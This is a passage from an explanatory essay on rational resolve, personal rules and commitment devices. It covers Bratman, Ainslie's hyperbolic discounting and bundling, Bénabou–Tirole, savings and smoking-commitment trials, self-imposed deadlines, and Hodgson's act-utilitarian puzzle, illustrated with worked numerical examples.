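| What is different | Example at the party | Does it justify reopening? |
|---|---|---|
| She has new information | Her employer has cancelled tomorrow's early meeting | Yes, if it matters enough to be worth the trouble |
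| Her preferences have changed as she expected | She now wants a drink | Not by itself |
| A cost that she allowed for has arrived | The party is duller without alcohol | Not by itself |

If she planned to stay sober because of the meeting, its cancellation removes the reason for her plan, and she can reconsider by the standard she used in the morning. New information doesn't always justify reconsidering, as the theatre tickets show. Holton also warns that temptation can lead people to convince themselves that a resolution rested on a mistake. She can check by asking whether she would have thought the new information important that morning.

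When she made the resolution, she expected to want a drink, so the desire is not new information. If an expected desire justified reconsidering, no resolution against temptation could work. But if the desire is much stronger than she expected, like the man's thirst, its strength is new information. A person might also welcome a change in her preferences that she foresees. Someone who expects to grow fonder of the countryside has no reason to resolve now against ever moving there.

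She can face a drawback she allowed for without any change in what she wants. She already knew that staying sober would make the party duller, and she took this into account when she valued it at 10, so subtracting the dullness again would count it twice. Staying sober also still has a benefit to come, a clear head in the morning. The stranded driver also allowed for his payment, but he has already had the benefit by the time he pays, so MacIntosh's reply to the charge of double counting applies to him. Even so, he has learned nothing new that would justify reopening the question.

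### Is it rule worship?

J. J. C. Smart accused fellow utilitarians who judged acts by rules, and rules by their consequences, of "superstitious rule-worship". Suppose someone made a promise to a man dying on a desert island, and breaking it would now have the best consequences. If the only reason for having a rule about promises is its good consequences, it is hard to see why anyone should follow it here. A resolute chooser faces the same charge if she values her policy for its results but keeps to it when she can see that another act would have better ones.

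Bratman thinks this charge succeeds against McClennen, and he limits his own theory to avoid it. On his theory, someone must reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to abandon it, even after counting the trouble of reconsidering, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. The woman at the party arguably has such a reason, because she knows that temptation affects her judgement. The recipient of the toxin offer and the driver at his door do not. Bratman therefore avoids rule worship, but his theory does not justify acting on a useful disposition when doing so only makes the agent worse off.

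Bratman makes a partial exception for the design of artificial agents. A designer who wants a planning system to do well over the long run can build in whichever strategy for reconsidering plans works best, and he conjectures that this might be McClennen's. Only the designer reasons about consequences, and only about those of the strategy. Smart's problem arises for agents who try to justify both their rules and their particular acts, so it would presumably return if the system did this too.

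Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) begins with a related worry, that committing to an option seems redundant if the option is best anyway and irrational if it is not. Her encyclopedia entry describes a case that makes this dilemma less convincing. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each sending slightly more electric current through his body than the last. Every week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up. At the top he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would much rather have stayed at 0.

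If the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 15, the plan is not redundant, because he will prefer 16 when he gets there. Nor is it irrational, because always following his preference for the next setting leads to a result he finds unacceptable at every stage. Andreou (2023) argues that being rational requires responding to such judgements of what is acceptable, as well as to preferences. She reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should stop at some point, but no such agreement about whether to drink the toxin.

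Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan at all. In their example, someone takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second of surfing will keep her from finishing the memo, but enough of them will. She has to stop in good time, but not necessarily at a moment she chose in advance. Similarly, the self-torturer would do no harm by stopping at 16 instead of 15, so the case shows why he must stop somewhere but not why he must keep exactly to his plan. The woman at the party can use this argument only if she sees tonight's drinking as part of a series, since one evening's drinking may do her very little harm.

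## How can personal rules enforce themselves?

Holton's smoker keeps her resolution by not reconsidering it. But people sometimes do reconsider, think hard about the cigarette, and still refuse it. Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that a theory of willpower must explain these refusals, and that Bratman's and McClennen's theories cannot, because they rely on people not reconsidering their plans.

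Ainslie, a psychiatrist, treats the will as intertemporal bargaining between a person's present and future selves, who want different things. A personal rule is like a truce between them. The person keeps the rule now because breaking it would destroy his confidence that he will keep it later.

### How a near reward overtakes a larger one

Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, so that each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. As two rewards draw nearer, their values then stay in the same ratio, and someone who prefers the larger one from a distance still prefers it close up. Ainslie starts instead from a hyperbolic curve, on which

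value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. The curve falls steeply over short delays and then flattens out.

Suppose that every third evening a man can either drink, which is worth 50 to him at once, or stay sober and have a good day worth 100 a day and a half later. Let k be 1, with delays in days. When the drink is in front of him, it is worth 50 and the good day is worth 100 / 2.5 = 40, so he drinks. Three days earlier, the drink was worth 50 / 4 = 12.5 and the good day 100 / 5.5 = 18.2, so he meant to stay sober. His preference changes half a day before the drink, when both are worth 33.3, although he has learned nothing new.

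Experimenters have found reversals like this in people and in pigeons. Ainslie reports that many people who chose $50 in one year over $100 in three years no longer chose the $50 when both payments were delayed by another three years. The excitement of an immediate reward cannot explain this result, because even the earliest payment was a year away.

### Adding up a series

If the man's choice tonight also settled what he would do on later evenings, he would compare two totals.

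| Evenings settled by one choice | Always drink | Always stay sober |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 78.6 |

When three evenings are grouped into one choice, staying sober is worth slightly more than drinking, and with four the difference is larger. Tonight's drink is worth more than tonight's sobriety only because it comes so soon, and the later drinks don't have that advantage. Psychologists call this grouping bundling. The totals assume what Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, call an additive model, in which a bundle is worth the sum of its discounted rewards.

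Bundling makes no difference to an exponential discounter. For him, the values of each later pair of rewards are tonight's values multiplied by some fraction, so the option worth more tonight is also worth more in total.

Many economists use a curve between the exponential and the hyperbolic. It reduces the value of every delayed reward by a fixed fraction, then discounts longer delays exponentially. Ainslie objects that if the exponential part is steep, distant rewards are worth too little for bundling to help. In his example, four rewards of 10 arrive ten days apart, starting ten days from now, and the first is worth 1 today. Together, the four are worth about 1.1 today on an exponential curve and 2.15 on a hyperbolic one.

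Ainslie grants that bundling could work on the economists' curve for someone who is already patient about the long run. Suppose the man values anything later than tonight at 40% of its amount, however late it comes. A single choice again favours drinking by 50 to 40, but choosing for two evenings together favours staying sober by 80 to 70. Bundling therefore does not depend on the hyperbolic curve, which matters more to Ainslie's further claim that bundling explains how impatient creatures become patient in the first place.

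### What a lapse puts at stake

The man can choose one evening at a time. Tonight, he most prefers the plan of drinking now and staying sober on the other three evenings, which is worth 88.6. If he were sure he would follow this plan, he would drink. Three days later, the same kind of plan would look best again.

Ainslie answers that the man cannot be sure. He has to predict his later conduct from his past conduct, and tonight's choice will be the most recent evidence. If he drinks tonight, he will have less reason to expect that he can stay sober. He will then have less reason to try the next evening, because one sober evening is worth little to him if he is going to drink on the others. A lapse tonight therefore risks the value of the whole series of sober evenings, which gives him a motive to refuse while he is looking at the drink.

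The totals in the table apply only if tonight's choice settles all the others. More realistically, a lapse lowers the chance that he will stay sober on later evenings. Drinking gains him 10 tonight. Over the next three evenings, staying sober is worth 14 more than drinking, so his rule holds only if a lapse would lower his chance of staying sober by more than 10/14, or about 71 percentage points. Over the next nine evenings, staying sober is worth 27 more, so the chance needs to fall by only about 37 points. A rule is easier to keep when more occasions depend on it.

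*Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (Ainslie, 2007) illustrates the bargain with a game for a lecture audience. Each person in turn says "cooperate", which earns everyone a dime, or "defect", which earns that person alone a dollar. Someone who cooperates gives up 90 cents, so she comes out ahead only if her example leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. If most people so far have cooperated, she may fear that her defection would end the run. No one has reason to punish a defector, since she will not play again, but she still loses if the people after her follow her example.

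Ainslie tells the audience that he will stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. If everyone knew who would play last, that person would take the dollar. The person before would then have nobody to influence and would take it too, and so would every earlier player, back to the first. The drinker's rule has the same weakness, because if he knew an evening was the last, he would compare 50 with 40 and drink. His rule can therefore enforce itself only if he cannot foresee the end of the series.

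### Experiments with bundled choices

Ainslie needs to show that people are more patient when they choose for a whole series, and also when they merely see one choice as a precedent. He reports that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both claims with undergraduates in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger sum a week later. The students then faced this choice five weeks in a row.

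- **Free:** the students chose separately each week.
- **Forced:** they chose once, at the start, for all five weeks.
- **Suggested:** they chose separately each week, but the experimenters told them that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time".

Far more students chose the larger sums in the forced condition than in the free one, with the suggested condition in between. The experimenters found the same difference between forced and free choices with slices of pizza instead of money.

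Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, let eight rats choose between a small amount of sugar water immediately and a larger amount later. In one condition, each lever press delivered the chosen reward once, and in the other, three times in a row. The rats chose the larger, later reward more often when it came in threes. Since rats do not share human ideas about prudence, Ainslie takes this as evidence that bundling rewards works through the discount curve itself.

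Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2010 with students, half of them smokers. The students chose between a smaller sum in one day and a larger one in ten days, and expected to make this choice four to six times, two weeks apart. Smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series at once or when the experimenters merely suggested that the first choice was a precedent. Non-smokers did not become more patient in either case. Ainslie suggests that they may already have been avoiding impulsive choices, but he offers this explanation only after seeing the result.

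The 2019 systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results. For *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022), Stein, Brown and colleagues recruited 302 smokers online and randomly assigned them to choices about gaining money or about losing it. Bundling increased the weight they gave to delayed losses more than the weight they gave to delayed gains. This matters for smoking because much of its harm is delayed.

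The evidence is much better for series than for precedents. In the forced condition, the students could not change their minds later, so their first choice committed them. Only the suggested condition tests whether a precedent can restrain someone who is still free to choose differently. Even there, the students may have wanted to appear consistent or guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. When Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether giving in today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He thinks people use precedents without noticing, but a critic could conclude that many do not use them at all.

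Ainslie says experiments can test only small parts of this process, so he also relies on a thought experiment by John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing today's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, smoking this one seems harmless. Refusing seems worth the effort only when her future smoking is in doubt, so Ainslie concludes that today's cigarette matters as a precedent for her later choices.

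This conclusion is premature, because today's cigarette might also affect tomorrow's smoking by strengthening a habit or renewing a craving for nicotine. The angel fixes the smoker's future, which rules out these influences along with the effect of the precedent, so we cannot tell from the story which of them had made refusing worthwhile.

### Self-reputation

In 2004 Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole rebuilt much of Ainslie's theory on the economists' discount curve. In their model, people do not know how strong their own willpower is. They remember what they did better than how strongly they were tempted, so they judge their willpower by their past acts. A lapse therefore damages their reputation with themselves.

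Suppose, using invented figures, that the drinker thinks he is equally likely to be strong-willed, in which case he stays sober every evening, or weak-willed, in which case he stays sober one evening in four. If he stays sober tonight, the probability that he is strong-willed rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, and his probability of staying sober on a later evening is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. If he drinks, he learns that he is weak-willed, and his probability of staying sober on a later evening is 0.25. The difference is 60 percentage points. He would need a difference of 71 points if three later evenings were at stake, but only 37 if nine were, so 60 is enough for nine evenings but not for three.

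Self-confidence helps people control themselves because it affects what they attempt. A man who expects to give in and drink by midnight has little reason to stay sober earlier in the evening. Outside constraints can weaken this confidence, because a man who stays sober in a town without alcohol learns nothing about his willpower.

### Is a precedent a reason?

In these figures, the man was already strong-willed or weak-willed before the evening began. Staying sober gives him good news about himself but does not make him strong-willed. Bratman objects to Ainslie on this basis, arguing that a choice is not worth making just because it is evidence of better choices later. If a neighbour always checks the forecast before she goes out, her umbrella is evidence of rain, but leaving it at home won't keep the afternoon dry.

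As Holton puts it, Ainslie assumes that if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future, and if I don't, I won't. Holton asks whether these conditionals give a person accurate information about himself, and compares the case to Newcomb's problem, in which someone's choice is evidence of what a predictor has already done.

Ainslie argues that self-prediction is recursive. What a person expects of himself affects what he does, which in turn affects what he expects. What the man does on his next free evening may depend on what he remembers of this one, whereas carrying an umbrella has no effect on whether it rains. Tonight's choice can therefore influence later choices as well as being evidence of them.

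How far this answers Bratman depends on how much of the 60-point difference is caused by staying sober. If a weak-willed man would drink on three evenings out of four whatever he thought of himself, tonight's choice is only evidence of how he will act later, and he loses nothing later by drinking tonight. If he would try harder after a success, staying sober causes some of the difference, and Bratman's objection does not apply to that part. Once the man counts this effect on his later conduct, staying sober may be the best thing he can do even by tonight's preferences, and so not a locally worse act.

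It is less clear why he should give a single lapse so much weight. He could decide the next evening that one lapse in fifty shows very little, and start again. If he expects to do that, a drink tonight puts little at risk, but if he expects a lapse to ruin everything, it probably will. Either expectation tends to be self-fulfilling, and Ainslie accepts that nobody can predict a person's choice from his incentives alone. Ainslie's theory can explain why a man who already treats his choices as precedents has reason to keep his rule, but it does not show that he ought to treat them that way.

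Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, defends keeping a rule without appealing to prediction. In an example like Ann's beer with dinner, a man has a general policy of drinking one glass of wine, but reconsiders it when he wants a second glass, just this once. Bratman adds to his earlier argument from regret by asking whether the policy or the preference has the authority to represent where the man stands. The policy organizes what he thinks and does over many months and helps connect the stages of his life, while his preference for a second glass governs only this evening. Bratman therefore thinks the policy has more authority, and that it can be rational to follow it.

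This could justify refusing the second glass, but it does not explain how the man manages to refuse it. He might agree that his policy represents him better than his present wish does, and drink anyway. Ainslie's account describes a motive he can feel as he decides, provided he sees tonight's glass as a precedent.

### Exceptions and rigid rules

If a drink on New Year's Eve would not affect what the drinker expects of himself on ordinary evenings, he can have it and lose nothing. But he can then make the same argument for his birthday, other people's birthdays and Saturdays. Ainslie thinks temptation depends less on how close a reward is than on whether the person can find a reason to treat the present occasion as an exception. Often the craving grows only after he has found such a reason.

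A rule is easier to defend if it draws a bright line, a boundary so obvious that no other stopping place seems as natural. The line between no alcohol and some alcohol is bright, but an overeater has to eat something and can always replace one diet with a slightly more generous one. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only about 5% of overweight dieters lost weight long term. Bright lines may explain part of the difference, but hunger and nicotine withdrawal also affect the body differently.

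A better example is the Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining takes little effort. They crave nicotine on other days, so the rule seems to make the difference. But they live among people who would disapprove if they smoked then, so the rule does not have to enforce itself without help.

When a rule fails, the person may give up on it altogether, because he no longer expects further restraint to achieve anything. Monterosso and colleagues found a related effect when they gave people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas false reports of their partners' moves. A false report of defection disrupted cooperation more, and for longer, than a false report of cooperation disrupted defection. If people respond to their own past choices in the same way, they lose confidence in a rule more easily than they regain it.

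The opposite danger is that a person treats too many choices as precedents. A saver may refuse to buy a winter coat he needs and can afford, because he fears that buying it would start him spending freely. Bénabou and Tirole use their model to explain miserliness, compulsive work and anorexia this way, and Ainslie also counts anorexia among the disorders of an overly rigid will. Such cases are awkward for Bratman's argument from authority. The miser's policy organizes his whole life, while his wish for a coat concerns one purchase, so the policy seems to have the stronger claim to represent him. Bratman could answer that the miser will regret going without the coat, but a thoroughgoing miser may be glad he saved the money.

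### An agent with no impatience

If k is 0, a reward is worth the same at any distance. The good day is then always worth 100 and the drink 50, or 300 and 150 over three evenings. The agent never prefers the drink, so it has no temptation to resist and needs no personal rule. An exponential discounter may be impatient, but its preferences do not reverse as a reward comes near, so it does not need a rule either. Ainslie points out that such agents would have no use for willpower.

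But patience does not solve the stranded driver's problem. The formula gives weight only to rewards still to come, so once he reaches his door, the ride has no weight, whatever the value of k.

The result changes if he expects to need another ride and knows the next driver will find out whether he paid this one. Another ride would be worth 900 to him after he paid for it. If he does not discount the future, paying tonight is worthwhile whenever it raises his chance of getting that ride by more than 100/900, or about 11 percentage points. If he discounts the future with k = 1 and the next breakdown is 30 days away, the ride is worth only 900/31, or about 29, to him now, so he would keep the 100 even if paying made the ride certain. An agent that does not discount the future therefore has more reason than other agents to protect its reputation, but its reputation gives it no reason to pay if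 it will never need another ride.

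## When does an outside commitment device work better than resolve?

Suppose the stranded driver has a family keepsake in his car that is worth 150 to him and nothing to anyone else. He gives it to the stranger, who will return it when the driver pays. At his door, the driver can keep his 100 and lose the keepsake, or pay and get it back. Paying leaves him 50 better off, so he pays, even if he is never self-denying, has no reputation to protect and thinks it over for an hour. The stranger can work this out, and so takes him home.

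### How devices work

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster says that a person binds himself when he decides to set something in motion in the outside world in order to make a later decision more likely, so a silent vow does not count. Ulysses binds himself by having his crew tie him to the mast, because the ropes remove the option of going to the sirens. In Schelling's example, an army that burns the bridge behind it also removes an option. It can no longer retreat, so its best response to an attack is to fight, and an enemy who had hoped to frighten it away may not attack at all.

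Other devices leave the option open but attach a penalty to it, as the keepsake does. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, retell an extreme case from Schelling, in which drug addicts wrote self-incriminating letters and left them in trust. If an addict relapsed, his letter would go to the person he most feared finding out.

A delay can be enough to change the choice when the problem is impatience. The drinker in the discounting example preferred a drink worth 50 now to a good day worth 100 a day and a half later. If he had to order each drink a day ahead, the drink would be worth 50/2 = 25 to him when he ordered and the good day 100/3.5 = 28.6, so he would order nothing.

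A person can also hand the choice to someone else. This helps only if the delegate has different motives or cannot receive new orders. A delegate who had the driver's criterion and was free to act on it would keep the 100 too. Ulysses stopped his crew's ears with wax, so they heard neither the song nor his pleas to untie him. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator with instructions he cannot change can refuse a concession that his employer would have made. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private motorist, because its reputation affects later claims. Extortionists likewise employ sadists to make their threats more credible.

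### Devices and resolve compared

The driver who hands over his keepsake never has to do something that is worse for him at the time, because handing it over is best for him in the desert and paying is best for him at his door. A follower of S can therefore use the device without settling the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier. Resolve has this advantage only when breaking a resolution would make the person lose something he still cares about, as in Ainslie's account of personal rules. But the device works only if the keepsake is worth more to the driver than the payment. If it were worth only 80, he would keep his 100 and give up the keepsake.

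Other people can also inspect a device more easily than a disposition. The stranger can hold the keepsake, whereas he would have to judge the driver's honesty from his face. Visibility matters less when someone is only fighting temptation, since nobody else needs convincing, but an audience can still affect what people choose. Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, found that more people accepted a commitment when others could see their choice, perhaps because some wanted to look determined.

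Resolve costs no money, but it takes effort, and some people do not have enough resolve. A commitment device often has drawbacks even when it works. For example, someone who locks away her savings cannot use them for a medical bill.

She could instead resolve to leave the money alone unless she fell ill. A device includes such an exception only if someone has written it in. If Ulysses had seen a rock that his crew had missed, he could not have warned them, because they had wax in their ears and orders to ignore his signals.

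People can evade both outside commitment devices and their own resolutions. A saver who cannot withdraw her money may be able to borrow instead, and then she also pays interest. To evade a resolution, she only has to convince herself that today is an exception. A device is most useful when the person can foresee the temptation, has few ways around the restriction, and is unlikely to learn anything that would change the plan.

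### Do self-imposed deadlines help?

Ariely and Wertenbroch tested deadlines in an executive-education course at MIT, where 99 students each had to write three short papers. The 48 students in one section had evenly spaced deadlines. The 51 in the other chose their own dates before the second lecture and could not change them. Each day late lowered a paper's grade by 1%. The students who chose their own dates had good reason to pick the last day of the course for all three papers, since an earlier deadline could only lose them marks and they would get no feedback before the end. Only 12 of them, 27% of those with usable data, did so. The section's average deadlines were about 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course.

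Students who set their own deadlines earned an average of 85.67 on their papers, compared with 88.76 in the section with fixed deadlines. They also did worse on a final project, scoring 77 compared with 86. Those who spaced their deadlines evenly did almost as well as the students with fixed ones. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people want deadlines but set them badly. The course had no group without intermediate deadlines, so these grades cannot show whether self-imposed deadlines are better than none. The researchers also assigned whole sections to each condition, and the sections may have differed in other ways.

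In their second experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. People with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, people who set their own deadlines came next, and people with one final deadline found the fewest.

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated this experiment with 120 participants and doubled the pay. This time, deadlines had no detectable effect on errors found, lateness or earnings. Participants again wanted deadlines, and 37 of the 40 who could set their own did so for the first two texts.

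All 60 people in the original experiment finished all three texts, but 51 of the 120 in the replication never submitted the first one. The preprint also reports odd patterns in the original data. People who found many errors in one text were hardly more likely than others to find many in the next, whereas in the new data the correlations between texts were all above 0.8. The replication took place on computers more than twenty years later, which may account for some of the difference. But the conditions were otherwise so similar that the benefit's disappearance leaves it as weak support for self-imposed deadlines.

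Other experiments support the same conclusion. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, found that regular deadlines did not reduce procrastination on a long task. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines, but students facing strict deadlines performed worse. The replication preprint, drawing on their later published version, reports that the students left the work until shortly before the deadline and misjudged how hard it would be. Bisin and Hyndman also found signs that repeated tasks activated the students' own self-control, as Ainslie's theory of bundling would predict.

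### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a Philippine bank. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount he had set, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports that the offer raised savings by 81% on average, but that half the people who opened an account never made another deposit. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

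These savings may not all be due to self-control. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) note in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* that a locked account can also protect money from a spouse or from relatives who ask for help. Their own experiment dealt with smoking, a more personal temptation. A bank in the Philippines offered 781 smokers a contract to deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed would get the money back, and those who failed or missed the test would lose it to charity. Eighty-three smokers, or 11%, signed. By the end of six months, the average signer had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what he would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

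Smokers could evade the six-month test because the bank arranged it up to four weeks in advance, and abstaining for a few days could be enough to pass. The researchers therefore rely more on a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between about 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts untested people. If the contract caused this difference, its effects outlasted the penalty, perhaps because some people had formed new habits. In that case, an outside device could help people develop a disposition that lets them do without the device.

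However, the signers cannot account for the whole difference. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5% of the 515 smokers who received the offer passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5% of the control group, if everyone who did not take the test counts as a smoker. That is about 15 extra non-smokers, but only nine of the 49 signers in this wave passed, and some of those nine might have quit anyway. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have made quitting seem more desirable or more feasible, even to people who declined it. Chance may also explain part of the difference, which was at the edge of statistical significance in this wave.

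Most signers also had weekly visits from a bank employee who collected their deposits. About 12% of smokers signed when the offer included these visits, compared with about 4% when it did not. J-PAL, a research centre that summarizes such trials, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from contact with the collectors.

### Contracts that people choose and then break

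Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. John designed an experiment to study such failures. She recruited 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines, helped each of them draw up a savings plan for a coming expense, and gave them all an ordinary savings account. She offered a random half of them an account that committed them to regular instalments, with a penalty for default that they set themselves. She offered another quarter a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues studied.

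By the dates people had set for their goals, the offer of an instalment account had raised average savings by 429 pesos and the offer of a locked account by 148. The control group had saved an average of 27. But 55% of the people who opened an instalment account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of those who defaulted did so immediately after opening the account. Most clients either stopped at once or completed the plan, so occasional bad luck does not seem to explain the defaults. John attributes them to many people having chosen penalties too small to overcome their reluctance to save.

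A penalty that is slightly too weak can be worse than none, as the woman at the party shows. Once she is there, drinking is worth 8 to her and staying sober 6, so only a penalty above 2 will stop her. Suppose that in the morning she underestimates the temptation, expecting drinking to be worth only 7, and so thinks a penalty of 1.5 is enough. At the party she compares 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 with 6, so she drinks anyway and incurs the penalty. By her morning standard, the evening is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, compared with 4 if there had been no penalty and 7 if she had stayed at home.

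John's comparison with other studies shows that failure is common.

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 50% made another deposit |
| Locked savings account (John) | 42% | 21% made another deposit |
| Instalment account with a penalty (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Smokers' deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed at six months |
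| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting a gym | 12% | 63% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | About 14% | 34% attended at least one |

Someone who breaks a commitment may still be better off for having made it. Some smokers who failed the test said they had spent less on cigarettes. Branch and Mosenkis, in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, also describe an exception in which workers in India could choose a daily output target and accept half pay per unit if they missed it. The workers met their targets 97% of the time. They seem to have set modest targets that kept them from going home early. Devices may be better at helping people keep doing what they already do than at making them do much more.

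### Why do so few people buy them?

Standard models of present bias imply that people who know they are impatient should want to bind themselves. Yet Laibson (2015), in *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, observes that they rarely do. His model of procrastination suggests that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh its perceived benefits. One drawback is lost flexibility. If a task is easy on some days and very inconvenient on others, being free to choose the day is quite valuable, even to someone who tends to procrastinate.

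People may also underestimate how much they need a device. A device that guaranteed the woman at the party stayed sober would be worth 6 × (1 − *q*) to her in the morning, where 6 is the difference in value between a sober evening and a drunken one, and *q* is the chance that she would stay sober without it. If *q* is really 0.3, the device is worth 4.2. If she believes *q* is 0.9, she values it at only 0.6 and will not give up 1 to get it.

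The evidence suggests that people who buy commitment devices do not know themselves better than people who don't. In John's trial, people who were more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to open an account, though those who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less. People who fully understand their own weakness may have reason to refuse a device that is too weak.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give further reason for doubt. They offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many accepted a contract that penalized them for going too seldom, and it increased their attendance. But about half of them also accepted a contract that penalized them for going too often. Few people can have good reasons for both, so some of the demand probably reflects confusion or a tendency to say yes. When the researchers gave members information that made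 them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. The researchers estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on average.

Neither refusing nor accepting a device is therefore good evidence of self-knowledge. People who lack self-knowledge also find it hard to judge whether they can rely on resolve, and may do better by copying what has worked for others. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes people who choose an organization because its members have done well, and who accept its restrictions along with it. Someone might join a firm because its long-serving staff retire comfortably, without thinking about the pension contributions it deducts from her pay. She delegates the decision to save without having to predict her own behaviour.

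### Extortion, races and errors

The ability to bind oneself can help or harm other people, depending on how it is used. The devices considered so far protect someone from his own weakness or reassure someone else, but the same methods can make an extortionist's threat credible. If a man could arrange for a bomb to go off unless his neighbour paid him, and could no longer stop it himself, the neighbour could not rely on the argument that carrying out the threat would hurt them both. The kidnapper's prisoner, by contrast, gives his captor a hold over him in order to make a promise that helps both men.

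When two parties can both bind themselves, each has a reason to do so first. Suppose two firms are dividing 100. If neither is committed, they take 50 each. If only one has bound itself to accept nothing less than 80, the other does best to take 20. If both have, there is no deal and both get nothing. Each firm would therefore like to commit first and make sure the other learns of it before committing too. If they must choose simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.6. Committing is then worth 0.4 × 80 = 32, and holding back is worth the same, 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32. Each firm expects less than the 50 it would get if neither could commit, and 36% of the time they reach no deal.

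An automatic threat can also be carried out by mistake. If a nation hands its nuclear weapons to a machine, as Kavka imagined, its threat is believable even if no one wants revenge, but the machine will also fire if its sensors wrongly report an attack. Suppose the machine lowers the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 2% to 1% and has a 0.5% chance each year of firing by mistake. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, the machine is worth having unless its error rate rises above 1%. Even so, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in fifty years is about 22%. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, but a machine that fired automatically on such a report could have started a war.

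An internal disposition can be just as useful for extortion, as Parfit's threat-fulfiller showed. It is less suited to a race, because people cannot change their character quickly and others need time to notice the change. But two people known for never backing down will reach the same deadlock as the two firms if they make incompatible demands.

Someone who is disposed to retaliate can also be wrong about whether anyone has attacked him. Unlike the machine, he can use evidence that nobody foresaw, and stop when he discovers the mistake. This makes an accident less likely, but it also gives an enemy a new way to escape retaliation, by making it hard to tell who attacked.

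## Can act utilitarians who know each other's minds promise and tell the truth?

The stranger distrusts the stranded driver because each is looking after himself. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that they would still need something like a keepsake or a change of character even if both wanted whatever was best for everyone. He imagined a society of act utilitarians, who hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have better consequences. They are fully rational, always act on their theory, and know all this about one another. He concluded that they could not make use of promises, or even of ordinary statements.

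MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) quotes Hodgson's claim that acting on the utilitarian principle would probably have worse results than acting on more specific rules, "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle". If he is right, act utilitarianism is indirectly self-defeating, though that would not make it false. Hodgson's charge is more severe than Parfit's point about pure do-gooders, who would miss much of the happiness that comes from strong desires but could presumably still arrange to meet each other.

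### The circle of expectations

Suppose two act utilitarians, Whiff and Poof, have agreed to play tennis. If both go to the courts, the outcome is worth 10. If both stay at home and do something useful, it is worth 6, and if only one goes, it is worth 0. These figures measure the good of everyone concerned, so Whiff and Poof rank the outcomes alike. If Whiff thinks Poof will go with probability *p*, going has an expected value of 10*p* and staying at home has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*), so she should go only if *p* is above 0.375.

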